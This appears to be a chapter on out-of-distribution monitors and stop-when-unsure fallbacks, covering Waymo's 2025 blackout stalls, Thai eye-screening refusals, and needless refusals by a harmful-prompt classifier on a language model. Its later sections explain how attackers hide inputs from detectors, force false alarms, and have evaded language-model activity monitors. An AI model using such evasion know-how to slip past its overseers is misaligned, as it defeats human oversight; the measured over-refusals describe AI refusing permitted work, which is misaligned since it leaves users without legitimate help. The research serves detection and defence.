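On 20 December 2025, a power failure hit nearly a third of San Francisco and put out many traffic lights. Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving unit, had 829 robotaxis in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 pm. Its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns to cross. In some cases, though, a car first requests confirmation from a remote agent and waits for the reply. Waymo (2026) described what went wrong in a filing with the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services.

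Waymo has not published what triggers a request. It could be low confidence in the network's reading of the signal, a feature-distance score, or a hand-written rule, so this is a stop-when-unsure interlock but not a known case of OOD detection. It is still a good test of stopping and asking a human, the fallback that many envelope monitors would use.

Waymo reported that some signals were dark by noon and that its cars crossed them for several hours without notable trouble. At about 5 pm, the cars began sending the agents far more requests than usual, and the agents fell behind. Some cars waited at dark intersections for an answer, which added to the congestion. Waymo suspended rides at about 5:55 pm and sped up its efforts to park the cars or call them back to the depot. It resumed service the next day, except where the power was still out.

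Waymo counted 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in the affected area, nearly two per car and at least 53 hours in total. After more than 96% of the stops, the car resumed driving autonomously. Staff retrieved the remaining cars manually.

The 96% is not the share of false alarms. The count includes cars held up by ordinary traffic rather than dark signals, and when a car drove on after an agent's answer, the agent may have agreed with the car's plan or changed it. The share of requests in which the agent simply agreed would be the closest measure of a false-alarm rate, but Waymo's figures do not separate out those requests.

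Waymo's first public account, *Autonomously navigating the real world*, reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Even if every long stop had happened at a different dark signal, more than three quarters of the crossings would have had no long stop. An engineer who tested one car at one dark intersection would probably have found no problem.

### The city's account

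The city's transport agency replied two weeks later on behalf of the police, the fire department and the emergency dispatchers. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 reported incidents involving autonomous vehicles between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A quarter of the reports mention several vehicles, and a fifth mention emergency services.

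The best-documented harm is an ambulance that arrived 40 minutes late. Dispatchers sent it out at 5:14 pm, and a disabled Waymo car blocked it on the way. Staff called Waymo's hotline for emergency crews at 5:28 pm to have the car moved, and again at 5:55 pm to ask when help would come. The city does not report how the patient fared.

Another Waymo car blocked a fire crew on its way to a burning building, and a dispatcher who had called to have it removed was still on hold ten minutes later. Stalled cars also blocked city transit vehicles in seven incidents, delaying one of them by 41 minutes. Dispatchers called the hotline 31 times between about 3 pm and 8 pm and spent two hours and 36 minutes on these calls, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. Meanwhile, emergency calls from the public were about 40% above the daily average.

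The two accounts differ on several points:

| | Waymo | City |
|---|---|---|
| First trouble | About 5 pm, when requests surged | 2:20 pm, when a car was blocking traffic at the substation that caused the outage |
| After the ride service stopped at 5:55 pm | Cars were parking or returning to the depot | Reports peaked between 6 pm and 8 pm |
| Cars that emergency crews had to move | Two that the company knows of | At least four incidents |
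| Extent | 1,593 long stops, not all at dark signals | 42 reported incidents, probably an undercount |

Some of these differences are smaller than they look. The car at the substation may have stopped for a reason other than a dark signal, so both accounts of the early afternoon could be right. The peak probably came late because cars still had to park or drive back through the same dark intersections after rides were suspended. The city's figure for the number of cars that crews moved is more credible because it comes from the people who moved them.

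The city acknowledges that dispatchers and firefighters keep records to do their jobs rather than to evaluate robotaxis, and that the effects of stranded cars are hard to separate from those of the blackout. The rise from six incidents to 42 therefore doesn't measure the effect of the interlock alone.

Waymo has been slow to release data on the stalled cars. Axios reported in *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* that the company's representative declined at a hearing on 9 January to say how many cars had stalled, citing trade secrets. Three weeks later Waymo disclosed the totals, but the city still had no access to the length and location of each stop. Those details matter most for judging harm, because a two-minute stop on a quiet street adds as much to the total as a 40-minute stop in front of an ambulance.

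Crash statistics also leave out this kind of harm, because a car can hold up an ambulance without touching it. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports Waymo's claim that its cars are in 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, but that figure doesn't cover such delays.

### When one cause sets off every alarm

The blackout overwhelmed the agents because it caused hundreds of cars to request help at the same time. Suppose each of the 829 cars has a 1 in 1,000 chance of needing help in any hour. If the cars need help independently, the agents get less than one request an hour on average, which one person can handle. If a single cause affects every car, the agents may get no requests for 999 hours and 829 in the next. The rate per car is the same in both cases, so a benchmark or a conformal guarantee on false alarms for each car would not distinguish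 them.

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 agents were on duty worldwide in February 2026 to answer requests from 3,000 cars, or about one agent for every 43 cars. That is enough as long as most cars rarely need help.

A rough calculation shows how suddenly such a system can fail. Suppose all 829 cars are driving at once, all 70 agents are free to help them, and each request takes an agent one minute. If each car sends a request after every 20 minutes of driving, about 40 agents are busy at any time and no car waits long. If each car sends one after every five minutes, the agents can't keep up. They can answer at most 70 requests a minute, so each car gets an answer only once every 829/70 ≈ 11.8 minutes. It spends five of those minutes driving, one being helped and nearly six waiting. At any moment, about 410 cars, or half the fleet, would be stopped in the queue.

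The request rates in this example are invented, but the abrupt change is realistic. The agents keep up until the cars request help more often than about once every 11 minutes, and then a queue forms and persists. This may be why the first hours of the blackout went well.

Real queues can be worse than the calculation suggests. Soon after the event, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith offered several explanations, labelled as speculation, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*. One is that a poor system for sorting and assigning requests could cause longer delays than the shortage of agents alone. He also noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others. If the car at the front of a line is waiting for an answer, answering the cars behind it does not help, so the agents would have to treat the fleet as one system and free the cars in the right order.

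Smith also raises the possibility that a power failure could take down the wireless network. The same failure would then both trigger the fallback and disable it. An industrial press that stops when its power is cut doesn't have this weakness, because it needs nothing from outside to stay safe.

Waymo's cars could wait in a live traffic lane. If a car does this where a human driver would not, Smith doubts that it should be called fully self-driving. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, told a US senator that its trucks are designed to make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway, if no remote helper answers. It gave no evidence of how well this works when many trucks need to do it at once.

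A prompt answer can also be wrong. Waymo says that its agents only give advice and that the car may reject it. According to Senator Markey's office, which surveyed the industry, every company similarly claimed that its cars may reject dangerous advice, but a federal investigation of an incident with a Waymo car casts doubt on that claim.

### What Waymo changed

Waymo says it has added an internal alert that goes off when requests about dark signals rise suddenly, so that staff can respond sooner. It says it can now also mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces the number of requests. The company said it had set up the confirmation checks out of caution during its early deployment and was adjusting them to the size of its fleet.

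Marking a blackout region works much like raising a monitor's threshold there. The cars will make fewer needless stops, but humans will also check fewer of their decisions, including any wrong ones. The thousands of successful crossings suggest this tradeoff is reasonable at an ordinary dark signal. It is less clearly reasonable where a police officer is directing traffic by hand, which also happened during the blackout.

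The fix also addresses only one cause of a fleet-wide stop. An earthquake, a flood or a failed software update could also stop the whole fleet, and someone could try to stop it deliberately. The city therefore asked regulators to require emergency plans that grow with the fleet, and exercises to test them. New state rules address part of the problem. According to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*, companies must respond to calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds, and officials can order a fleet to leave or avoid an area within two minutes. A company whose hotline kept a dispatcher on the phone for 53 minutes would need far more staff or far fewer stalled cars to comply.

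### Robotaxis that failed to stop

Waymo's cars have also made the opposite error and kept going when they should have stopped. Nothing published connects these cases to the changes made after the blackout, and some of the cases happened before those changes.

In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, Waymo reported that its cars sometimes stopped for a school bus and then set off again while the bus's red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. Waymo updated the software, but most of the violations that regulators were examining in November 2026 happened after the update.

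In another case, the car detected the danger but its fallback was inadequate, so a better detector would not have helped. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) concerns cars that could detect a flooded lane that might be impassable and slow down, but not stop. In April 2026, an empty car encountered a flooded stretch of road that it could not cross.

The longest series of failures involved closed freeway lanes. Waymo's cars drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix once on 11 April 2026 and five times on 19 April, according to Neowin's *Waymo recalls self-driving software after cars enter closed freeway work zones*. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. In June, Waymo recalled the software of 3,871 vehicles (NHTSA, 2026) and restricted freeway driving while it worked on a remedy.

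The problem came back in the autumn. Rivers reports eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November. On 6 November, Waymo updated the software to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes (Wilkins, 2026, *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*). Three days later, three cars entered freeway lanes closed off with cones. The next day, a car tried to pass a police traffic break and drove briefly onto the shoulder. In a traffic break, a patrol car with its lights on weaves slowly across all the lanes to hold back the traffic behind it, often so that a crew can clear the road ahead (Hogan, *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*).

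California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways starting 11 November, calling its driverless freeway operations an "imminent hazard to public safety" (KQED, *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, 2026). Waymo stopped freeway driving across the country the following week. On 19 November it filed two recalls, and Rivers reads each as covering its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles. The company reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents, and it had no permanent remedy by the end of the month.

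The other recall concerns intersections where a person directs the traffic. It came after a collision involving a car that had been following an officer's directions until something temporarily blocked its view of the officer, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Waymo had finished updating the software on 6 November. A cautious driver who loses sight of the officer waits, and a car should too if its last instruction was to stop. But a car that waits whenever it can't see the officer could block the intersection, as the cars in the blackout did.

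An envelope monitor might not have prevented these incidents. Cones and closure signs are common on American roads, so Waymo's training data probably includes many of them. A monitor that checked only for unfamiliar inputs could therefore have accepted the scenes that the cars misread. A traffic break is rarer, but its unusual feature is the police car's movement over several seconds, and a single frame shows only a police car ahead on a freeway.

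Misses can share a cause, just as alarms can. Five of the Phoenix incidents happened on one day, and on another day seven cars in the Bay Area made the same mistake. When one car misreads a closure, others with the same software are likely to misread it in the same way.

Waymo's interim remedy, keeping the cars off freeways, does not require a car to estimate how unfamiliar a situation is, because a map is enough to identify a freeway. This restriction of the operational design domain is reliable because it is crude, but it also prevents every freeway trip that the car would have completed safely.

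### Refused photographs in Thai eye clinics

The automated eye-screening system that Google tested in Thailand in 2018 and 2019 also stopped when unsure. It looked for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can blind people with diabetes if untreated. Nurses in Thai clinics were already photographing patients' eyes and sending the pictures to specialists, but results took up to ten weeks. Google's system could read a photograph within minutes.

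For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (2020), Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed the system in 11 clinics and interviewed the nurses who used it. The software checked each photograph's quality and rejected any that were blurred or partly dark, even if the network could have made a confident prediction. In the first six months, it rejected 393 of 1,838 photographs, or 21%.

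This check measured image quality rather than distance from the training data, so, like Waymo's interlock, it was not strictly an OOD detector. But a blurred or dark retinal photograph is a covariate shift, and a monitor that rejected such shifts would have had much the same effect.

The conditions in the clinics explain many of the refusals. A clear photograph requires a wide pupil, which requires a dark room, and only two of the 11 clinics had a dedicated room that they could darken. A clinic's poor lighting affects every patient photographed there, so refusals would tend to cluster in particular clinics. The system also needed an internet connection to upload the photographs, and when the connection failed for two hours at one clinic, the nurses screened only about 100 patients instead of the usual 200.

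The share of patients affected may have been higher than the 21% of photographs refused, because each patient has two eyes. If one refusal is enough to send a patient elsewhere, the share would range from 21% if both eyes always failed together to 1 − 0.79² ≈ 38% if refusals were independent. The real figure was probably in between, since both photographs are taken in the same room.

Patients whose photographs the system refused were referred to a specialist at a hospital, usually on another day. For some, this meant a long journey and lost wages. Nurses spent time retaking photographs, and were frustrated when the system refused one that they could see showed a healthy eye. Some nurses discouraged patients from joining the study because they feared it would cause needless hardship. Operators of industrial machines bypass safety interlocks for similar reasons.

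A refusal can also lead to missed disease. Suppose the system refuses 210 of 1,000 patients and refers them elsewhere, 21 of them have retinopathy that needs treatment, and half of those referred never make the journey. About ten cases then go undetected. If the network had instead read the poor photographs and found only 80% of the disease, it would have missed about four. These numbers are invented, but they show that a strict quality check can do more harm than the errors it prevents if enough patients never reach the fallback.

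The researchers later changed the fallback so that specialists would review refused photographs together with the patient's records, and a refusal no longer led automatically to a hospital trip. This made refusals much less burdensome without requiring the network to read photographs it could not read reliably, but it took more of the specialists' time, which the system was meant to save.

The network itself performed well in a later Thai study. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning in a multisite national screening programme* (Ruamviboonsuk, Tiwari and colleagues, 2022) reports on 7,651 patients at nine clinics. The system detected 91.4% of sight-threatening cases, while specialists who reviewed the photographs detected 84.8%, with almost the same rate of false positives. The clinics referred 31.5% of the patients, a figure that combines referrals for signs of disease,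 unreadable photographs and poor eyesight.

*Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant et al., 2025) evaluated a much larger deployment of Google's system, using a sample of patients from 45 sites in Tamil Nadu. The system identified about 97% of patients with severe disease and correctly cleared about 96% of the others. These percentages don't show how many people left a clinic without a reading. For example, a system that rejects 21% of photographs and reads 95% of the rest correctly gives a correct reading for only 75% of all photographs.

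## Adversaries who hide from a monitor or set it off

The dark signals in San Francisco and the blurred photographs in Thailand arose by accident, but an attacker can choose inputs to defeat an envelope monitor. One attacker might alter a picture of a bicycle until the monitor classifies it as familiar and the car's network confidently labels it a truck. Another might alter an ordinary picture of a pedestrian so that the network mislabels it without setting off the alarm. A third might set off the alarm deliberately to stop the car.

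A defence against one of these aims can make another easier. A stricter threshold catches more manipulated pictures, but it also lets a smaller change stop the car.

### Accidental and chosen inputs

A published miss rate is an average over some collection of unfamiliar inputs, but an attacker does not choose inputs at random. Suppose a monitor misses 1 in 1,000 unfamiliar pictures, and an attacker can try 5,000 variants of a picture on a copy of the monitor. If each variant independently has that chance of passing, the probability that at least one passes is 1 − 0.999^5,000, or about 99.3%. A deliberate search usually needs far fewer attempts than random trials, and the resulting picture may work on every car with the same software.

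The bound on misses that Sinha and colleagues proved for a taxiing aircraft doesn't help here, because it holds only if new faults come from the same source as the recorded ones. Combining evidence over successive frames doesn't help much either if the altered object stays in view.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) examined ten methods for spotting manipulated inputs and found that many failed even when the attacker did not know which one was in use. Many later detectors failed once attackers took them into account. Researchers have also evaded monitors of language models' internal activity.

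### Why detecting tampering is nearly as hard as seeing through it

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a network give a wrong answer. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proves that detecting such an input is not much easier than classifying it correctly.

A classifier with a detector attached either labels an input or rejects it. It is robust to changes of up to size ε on a given picture if it labels the original correctly and either correctly labels or rejects every version altered by at most ε. The size of a change could be, for instance, the largest change in any pixel's brightness.

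This system can be turned into a classifier that never rejects a picture. Given a picture that an attacker has altered by at most ε/2, the new classifier searches all pictures within ε/2 of it for one the detector accepts, and returns that picture's label. The search always succeeds, because the original picture is in range and the detector accepts it. Any picture the search finds is within ε/2 + ε/2 = ε of the original, so its label is right.

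For example, suppose the detector is robust to changes of up to 8 brightness levels out of 255, and an attacker has altered a picture of a pedestrian by 4 levels. The search covers every picture within 4 levels of the altered one. Some of these differ from the original by as much as 8 levels, but the detector rejects any that it would otherwise mislabel. Similarly, in coding theory, a code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

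The search would be far too slow for a car, so the new classifier has no direct use, but it helps check claims about detectors. It needs no more training data than the detector did, and Tramèr argues that a shortage of data seems to limit robust classifiers more than a shortage of computing time does. Anyone who claims to detect attacks of size ε is therefore also claiming, in effect, to classify correctly under attacks of size ε/2, which many researchers have tried to do with limited success.

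Tramèr applied this check to 14 published detectors. For 12 of them, the reported results implied a classifier far more robust than the best one known at the time. One of the 12 was the Mahalanobis score, which Lee and colleagues had also proposed for catching adversarial examples. If their CIFAR-10 results held for all attacks of up to 20 brightness levels, they would imply a classifier that was right on at least 81% of pictures under attacks of up to 10 levels, while the best known classifier managed 59%. Most of the 14 papers had tested their detectors only on a fixed set of attacks, which does not reliably show what a determined attacker could do.

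The proven robustness figures fit the theorem closely. The best proven classifier in the comparison was right on 39% of CIFAR-10 pictures under changes of up to 4 levels, and the best proven detector reached 37% under changes of up to 8.

The theorem also works in reverse. Rejecting any input that has a differently labelled one within ε/2 turns a classifier robust to ε/2 into a detector robust to ε. But if the classifier resists attack on only 39% of pictures, the detector will reject or mislabel the other 61% even when nobody has altered them, which makes it impractical for a car that stops at each rejection.

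None of this makes robust detection impossible. The theorem also leaves out some realistic attacks, such as a sticker on a road sign, because a sticker's size is not the kind of distance the proof needs. The theorem concerns ordinary inputs that have been manipulated and still have a correct label to recover. Hiding a foreign input is a separate problem, because a novel object such as the bicycle has no correct label. Researchers have been able to prove more about that problem.

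### Guaranteed low confidence far from the data

Hein and colleagues had proved that ordinary networks tend to become more confident as inputs move away from the training data. Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know*, changed the design so that confidence must fall instead. They fit one simple density model to ordinary pictures and another to a large collection of foreign ones, and use the two densities to decide how far to trust the classifier:

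p(y|x) = [p(y|x, in) · p(x|in) + (1/M) · p(x|out)] / [p(x|in) + p(x|out)].

Here p(y|x, in) is the classifier's usual probability for label y, M is the number of classes, and p(x|in) and p(x|out) are the two densities. Where p(x|out) is much higher than p(x|in), every class gets a probability close to 1/M. The formula changes the classifier's confidence in the most probable label but never changes which label that is.

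Each density is a sum of about 100 bell curves, and those for foreign pictures are at least twice as wide as those for ordinary ones. Far enough out, a wide bell curve is always higher than a narrow one. Suppose inputs are single numbers and both densities are centred on 0, with a standard deviation of 1 for ordinary inputs and 2 for foreign ones. If the car's three-class network gives its label 100% confidence everywhere, the corrected confidence is 78% at the centre, 54% at a distance of 2 and 34%, barely above a third, at a distance of 4.

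The same formula limits the confidence throughout a region around a picture. Meinke and Hein took 200 images of random noise and calculated, for each, a region in which their network's confidence could not exceed 1.1 divided by the number of classes, or 11% with ten classes. They then searched these regions for inputs that other detectors would accept. On CIFAR-10, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis score fell from 1.00 on the plain noise to 0.00 on the altered noise, and that of an ensemble of five networks fell from 0.97 to 0.00. A method that trains on attacked foreign pictures still detected the altered noise almost perfectly, but without a proven guarantee.

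The guarantee raised the error rate from 5.6% to 5.8% on CIFAR-10 and from 23.3% to 25.9% on CIFAR-100. But random noise is especially easy to recognize as foreign. *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein, 2020) reports that the same guarantees provide no useful assurance for slightly altered photographs of real things.

### Certified bounds around real pictures

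Bitterwolf and colleagues bound the network's confidence on real pictures by following intervals through the network. Suppose an attacker may change each pixel by at most 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is about 2.5 brightness levels. Each pixel then lies in a known interval, and so does the output of every neuron that depends on it. If a neuron computes 2a − b, with a between 0.49 and 0.51 and b between 0.29 and 0.31, its output lies between 0.67 and 0.73. Repeating this calculation layer by layer gives an upper limit on the network's confidence under any permitted change. The intervals resemble the ranges of a box monitor, but they contain all the values an attacker could produce instead of all the values seen in training.

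During training, the program lowers this ceiling on millions of foreign pictures. The researchers then calculate a guaranteed AUROC, the value the AUROC would have if every foreign picture reached its ceiling. For a network trained on house numbers, with CIFAR-10 as the foreign pictures and changes of up to 0.03, the guaranteed AUROC was 0.98. The network was also slightly more accurate than one trained normally.

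The task was much harder with CIFAR-10 as the ordinary data, partly because the foreign training pictures included some of the same kinds of object. Training could lower the upper bound on confidence for those pictures only by making the network less sure of ordinary pictures too. The researchers therefore applied the strict bound only to the easiest 80% of the foreign pictures in each batch. The intervals also widen with every layer, so the researchers could use only fairly shallow networks, with an accuracy of about 90%.

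*Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free* (Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein, 2021) avoids most of the loss of accuracy by using two networks. A small certified network estimates the probability q that a picture is ordinary, and a standard deep network classifies the picture. The final probability of each label is q times the deep network's probability plus (1 − q)/K, where K is the number of classes. If no permitted change to the picture can raise q above 0.2, then with ten classes the confidence cannot exceed 0.2 + 0.8/10 = 0.28, whatever the deep network outputs.

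They compared this design with the earlier one and with outlier exposure, the training on foreign pictures that Hendrycks and colleagues introduced. CIFAR-10 supplied the ordinary pictures, CIFAR-100 the foreign ones, and the attacker could change each pixel by 0.01:

| Method | Accuracy | AUROC, no attack | AUROC, under attack | Guaranteed AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure | 94.9% | 0.91 | 0.01 | None |
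| Certified network of 2020 | 87.4% | 0.77 | 0.57 | 0.47 |
| Divided design of 2021 | 95.0% | 0.90 | 0.47 | 0.46 |

The guaranteed AUROC of 0.46 assumes that an attacker has altered every foreign picture in the worst possible way and left the ordinary ones alone. It is slightly below the 0.5 expected from guessing, but it is a large improvement on 0.01.

The guarantee is still of little use to someone who has to set a threshold. With the threshold set to accept 95% of ordinary pictures, the divided design missed 48% of the foreign pictures without an attack and 99.7% with one. The proof guarantees only that it never misses more than 99.9%. The small certified network on its own had a better guarantee, at most 87.5% missed, but it missed 84% even without an attack. Meinke and colleagues acknowledge that no method of the time could give a useful bound on misses at this threshold.

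Proofs are still worth having, because tests can be badly misleading. The same researchers retested networks from an earlier defence whose reported detection was almost perfect under changes of up to 8 levels. With a better search and changes of only 2.5 levels, its CIFAR-100 network had an AUROC of 0.002 on CIFAR-10 pictures.

### Robustness tests from 2025 and 2026

Training on attacked pictures is the main alternative to a proof. *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!* (2022) reports that certified defences performed worse than this training at changes of up to 8 levels, a common standard. *HALO* (2025) uses a simple two-dimensional example to argue that a network trained to classify attacked ordinary inputs correctly can still accept attacked foreign ones, so training has to include attacks on both.

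Even then, detectors are only partly robust. The detector in *RODEO* (2025) averaged 83.7% on unaltered pictures and 63.5% under attack. Another method in the paper scored higher on unaltered pictures, at 86.5%, but fell to 0.3% under attack. A developer who compared the two on an ordinary benchmark would choose the one that an attacker can defeat almost every time.

*Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2025) found that, among detectors without such training, the Mahalanobis score generally held up best, while ASH, the best score in the 2023 ImageNet comparison, did badly. This is hard to reconcile with the Mahalanobis score's collapse around noise images. The two tests used different images and attacks, and a ranking under one attack may not hold under another.

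Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026), in *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, tested both hiding and forced alarms. Their method, ROSS, makes 25 noisy copies of each picture, computes an existing score for every copy, and takes the median. It also measures how much the 25 scores vary, because scores for foreign pictures tend to be less stable. These are the AUROCs on CIFAR-10 for simple confidence and for the most robust version of ROSS:

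| Score | Attacker's aim | 2 levels | 4 levels | 8 levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | Make foreign pictures look familiar | 0.58 | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| Confidence | Make ordinary pictures raise alarms | 0.68 | 0.49 | 0.28 |
| ROSS | Make foreign pictures look familiar | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| ROSS | Make ordinary pictures raise alarms | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.59 |

Changes of 4 levels, which are hard to see, were enough to make simple confidence no better than chance, whether the attack was meant to hide from the monitor or set it off. ROSS did much better and protected equally well against both kinds of attack, but at 10 frames a second it would have to run the car's network 250 times a second. The attacks targeted the underlying score rather than ROSS as a whole, so the comparison probably overstates how well ROSS resists attack.

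*TriScore* (Gursoy and Mansard, 2026) combines the energy score with two other signals: how close the network is to changing its label, and whether its answer changes when the picture is mirrored or cropped. An attacker who fools one signal may not fool the others. On all four ImageNet networks tested, TriScore had a better average AUROC under attack than the 15 other detectors, several of which fell almost to chance on at least one network. But the attacks were designed to fool only the network, so these results do not show how well TriScore would work against an attacker who also tried to fool the detector.

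All these attackers could change individual pixels, and they usually knew the whole network. An attacker at the roadside has neither advantage, so the figures describe a worst case. They are still the right figures for judging whether a monitor is secure, rather than only useful against accidents.

### Forced stops

An adversary can stop a robotaxi without altering its camera images. In the summer of 2023, activists in San Francisco protested against the expansion of robotaxi services by putting traffic cones on the bonnets of driverless cars, which made the cars stop and stay where they were. The cones may have triggered a rule about obstacles or blocked sensors rather than an envelope monitor, but an envelope monitor would be vulnerable to the same trick, since few training sets include images taken with a cone on the car's own bonnet.

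The car had good reason to stop, because an object on the bonnet can block a sensor or fall into the road. The weakness was in the fallback, so a more accurate monitor would not have solved the problem. The fallback let anyone with a cone take a car out of service and block a lane with it.

The usual guarantees don't cover forced stops either. A conformal limit on false alarms fails here because nobody put cones on the cars during the calibration drives. Tramèr's definition of a robust detector counts every rejection of an altered input as a success, even if the car would have handled that input correctly. A stricter definition could require the system to accept and correctly label every ordinary picture altered by up to ε, but such a system would be a classifier robust to ε, so it would lose the factor of two gained from being allowed to reject.

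Limiting what an alarm can do is therefore more practical. On Boeing's experimental taxiing aircraft, for example, someone who set off the envelope monitor could prolong a stop but not cause one. A prankster could still make a robotaxi lose its fare, but if the car left the traffic lane before waiting for help, it would be much less likely to delay an ambulance.

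## Text models: detecting unfamiliar prompts and unreliable outputs

An engineer can say roughly what lies outside the training data of a car's network, which learns from a limited set of street scenes. This is harder for a large language model, because it learns from much of the written web and almost any prompt resembles something in its training data. Before fitting an envelope monitor to such a model, an operator therefore has to decide what the monitor should compare prompts with.

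### Three reference sets

Suppose a bank uses a language model to answer customers' questions, and someone asks it in Swahili for a bread recipe. Whether this request is unfamiliar depends on the reference set:

- The pretraining text is the huge collection of web pages and books from which the model first learned to predict words. It contains both Swahili and bread recipes, so the request is familiar.
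- Task-specific training comes later and uses far fewer examples, which teach the model to follow instructions, refuse harmful requests or do one job such as summarising. If those examples are all in English, the request is unfamiliar because of its language.
- The expected traffic is whatever the operator thinks customers will send. A bread recipe is outside it in any language.

Pretraining text is a poor reference set for a monitor because so little lies outside it. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) argue in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* that a model can misbehave even in situations its pretraining text covers well, because models learn which behaviour is acceptable mostly from later training.

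### Scoring summaries and translations

An early study of generated text, *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models* (Ren, Luo and colleagues, 2022), used task-specific training data as its reference for familiar inputs. The researchers trained PEGASUS, a summarising network, on BBC news articles with one-sentence summaries, then gave it articles from other publishers, stories from Reddit, and chat conversations.

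In PEGASUS, an encoder processes the document and a decoder produces the summary. Each computes a list of numbers for every token (a word or part of a word). The average of these lists over the document is the input embedding, and the average over the summary is the output embedding. The researchers fitted one Gaussian distribution to the input embeddings of 10,000 BBC articles and another to the embeddings of the summaries that came with them. They scored new text by its Mahalanobis distance from the corresponding distribution.

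They also adapted the relative Mahalanobis score, this time subtracting the distance to a background cloud fitted to general web pages. A positive score means a document is closer to the general web than to BBC news. For summaries, they fitted the background cloud to PEGASUS's own summaries of web pages, which include the kinds of bad summary that the network produces on unfamiliar text.

The obvious alternative is perplexity, the model's own surprise at its text. If the model gave the T tokens of a summary the probabilities p_1, …, p_T, the perplexity is

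exp(−(1/T) Σ log p_t).

A four-token summary with probabilities 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5 has a perplexity of about 2.8, as if the model had chosen each token from 2.8 equally likely ones. These are the AUROCs for telling each collection from BBC articles:

| Score | CNN and Daily Mail | 38 news publishers | Reddit stories | Chat conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity of summary | 0.424 | 0.665 | 0.909 | 0.851 |
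| Mahalanobis, document | 0.651 | 0.799 | 0.974 | 0.995 |
| Relative Mahalanobis, document | 0.828 | 0.930 | 0.998 | 0.999 |
| Relative Mahalanobis, summary | 0.958 | 0.962 | 0.998 | 0.998 |

Perplexity did worse than chance at distinguishing CNN and Daily Mail articles from BBC ones, because PEGASUS tended to assign higher probability to its summaries of the CNN and Daily Mail articles. Averaging perplexity over ten dropout passes raised the AUROC only to 0.497.

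In one example of a common failure, the network summarised a story about a man who fled the police by jumping into a creek as "All images are copyrighted." Human raters gave this summary the lowest possible mark. Its perplexity may well be low, because a stock sentence is easy to predict token by token, but its embedding is unlike that of a real news summary.

In a second experiment, with a network that translated English into French, the relative score on the English input detected computing texts (0.959) and the Koran (0.957). It failed on legal texts (0.389), where no other score exceeded 0.511. Ren and colleagues note that the legal texts shared more of their vocabulary with the training data than any other test set.

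The monitor accepted the legal texts, which was a miss by the OOD standard but correct by the error standard of Guérin and colleagues, because the network translated them better than anything else in the test. An automatic quality measure gave their translations 0.78, compared with 0.67 for held-out text from the training source and 0.49 for the Koran. The monitor detected a set of news sentences from 2014 with an AUROC of 0.80, which was a mistake by the error standard because their translations, at 0.73, were also better than those of the held-out text.

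### What withholding outputs gained

A monitor for a summariser can easily fall back on hiding the summary. The reader can still read the article, so a false alarm does much less harm than it would in a car.

To measure the benefit, the researchers had crowd workers rate 400 summaries, 100 each from the BBC, CNN/Daily Mail, Reddit and chat collections. Perplexity gave some indication of quality on BBC articles, with a rank correlation of 0.26 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none), but very little on chats (0.07). The relative Mahalanobis score of the summary was nearly useless on BBC articles (0.05) but did better on chats (0.31). Because the two scores were useful on different collections, the researchers combined them by adding each summary's percentile ranks on the two.

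The gain was modest. When the average quality of the remaining summaries was plotted against the share withheld, the area under the curve rose from 0.458 with perplexity alone to 0.478 with the combined ranks. A regression on the same kinds of score reached 0.481. For translations, combining the ranks raised the area from 0.627 to 0.647. Withholding summaries by the combined score removed those of Reddit stories and chats first, and almost all the news summaries remained until about 30% of all summaries had been withheld. An operator who refused to summarise anything but news might therefore have got much of the same benefit.

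These networks are small and old by current standards, but researchers still work on the same task. Averaging over all tokens can hide a short strange passage in a long document, so *AP-OOD* (2026) uses information from individual tokens. It reports better detection in summarisation and translation.

### Classifiers that meet unfamiliar text

Monitors for chat models are also used to catch harmful or manipulated prompts and bad answers. Most are classifiers trained on labelled examples. Some, often called probes, work on the model's hidden states, another term for its features.

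The hidden-state classifier in *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) flagged an average of 1.1% to 1.4% of the prompts in seven harmless collections, depending on the language model. It flagged none of the coding or school maths problems, but 2.9% to 6.1% of the everyday instructions in the Alpaca collection, which are probably closer to what people ask a chat assistant. At a rate of 5%, someone who sends 20 prompts a day would get about one needless refusal a day.

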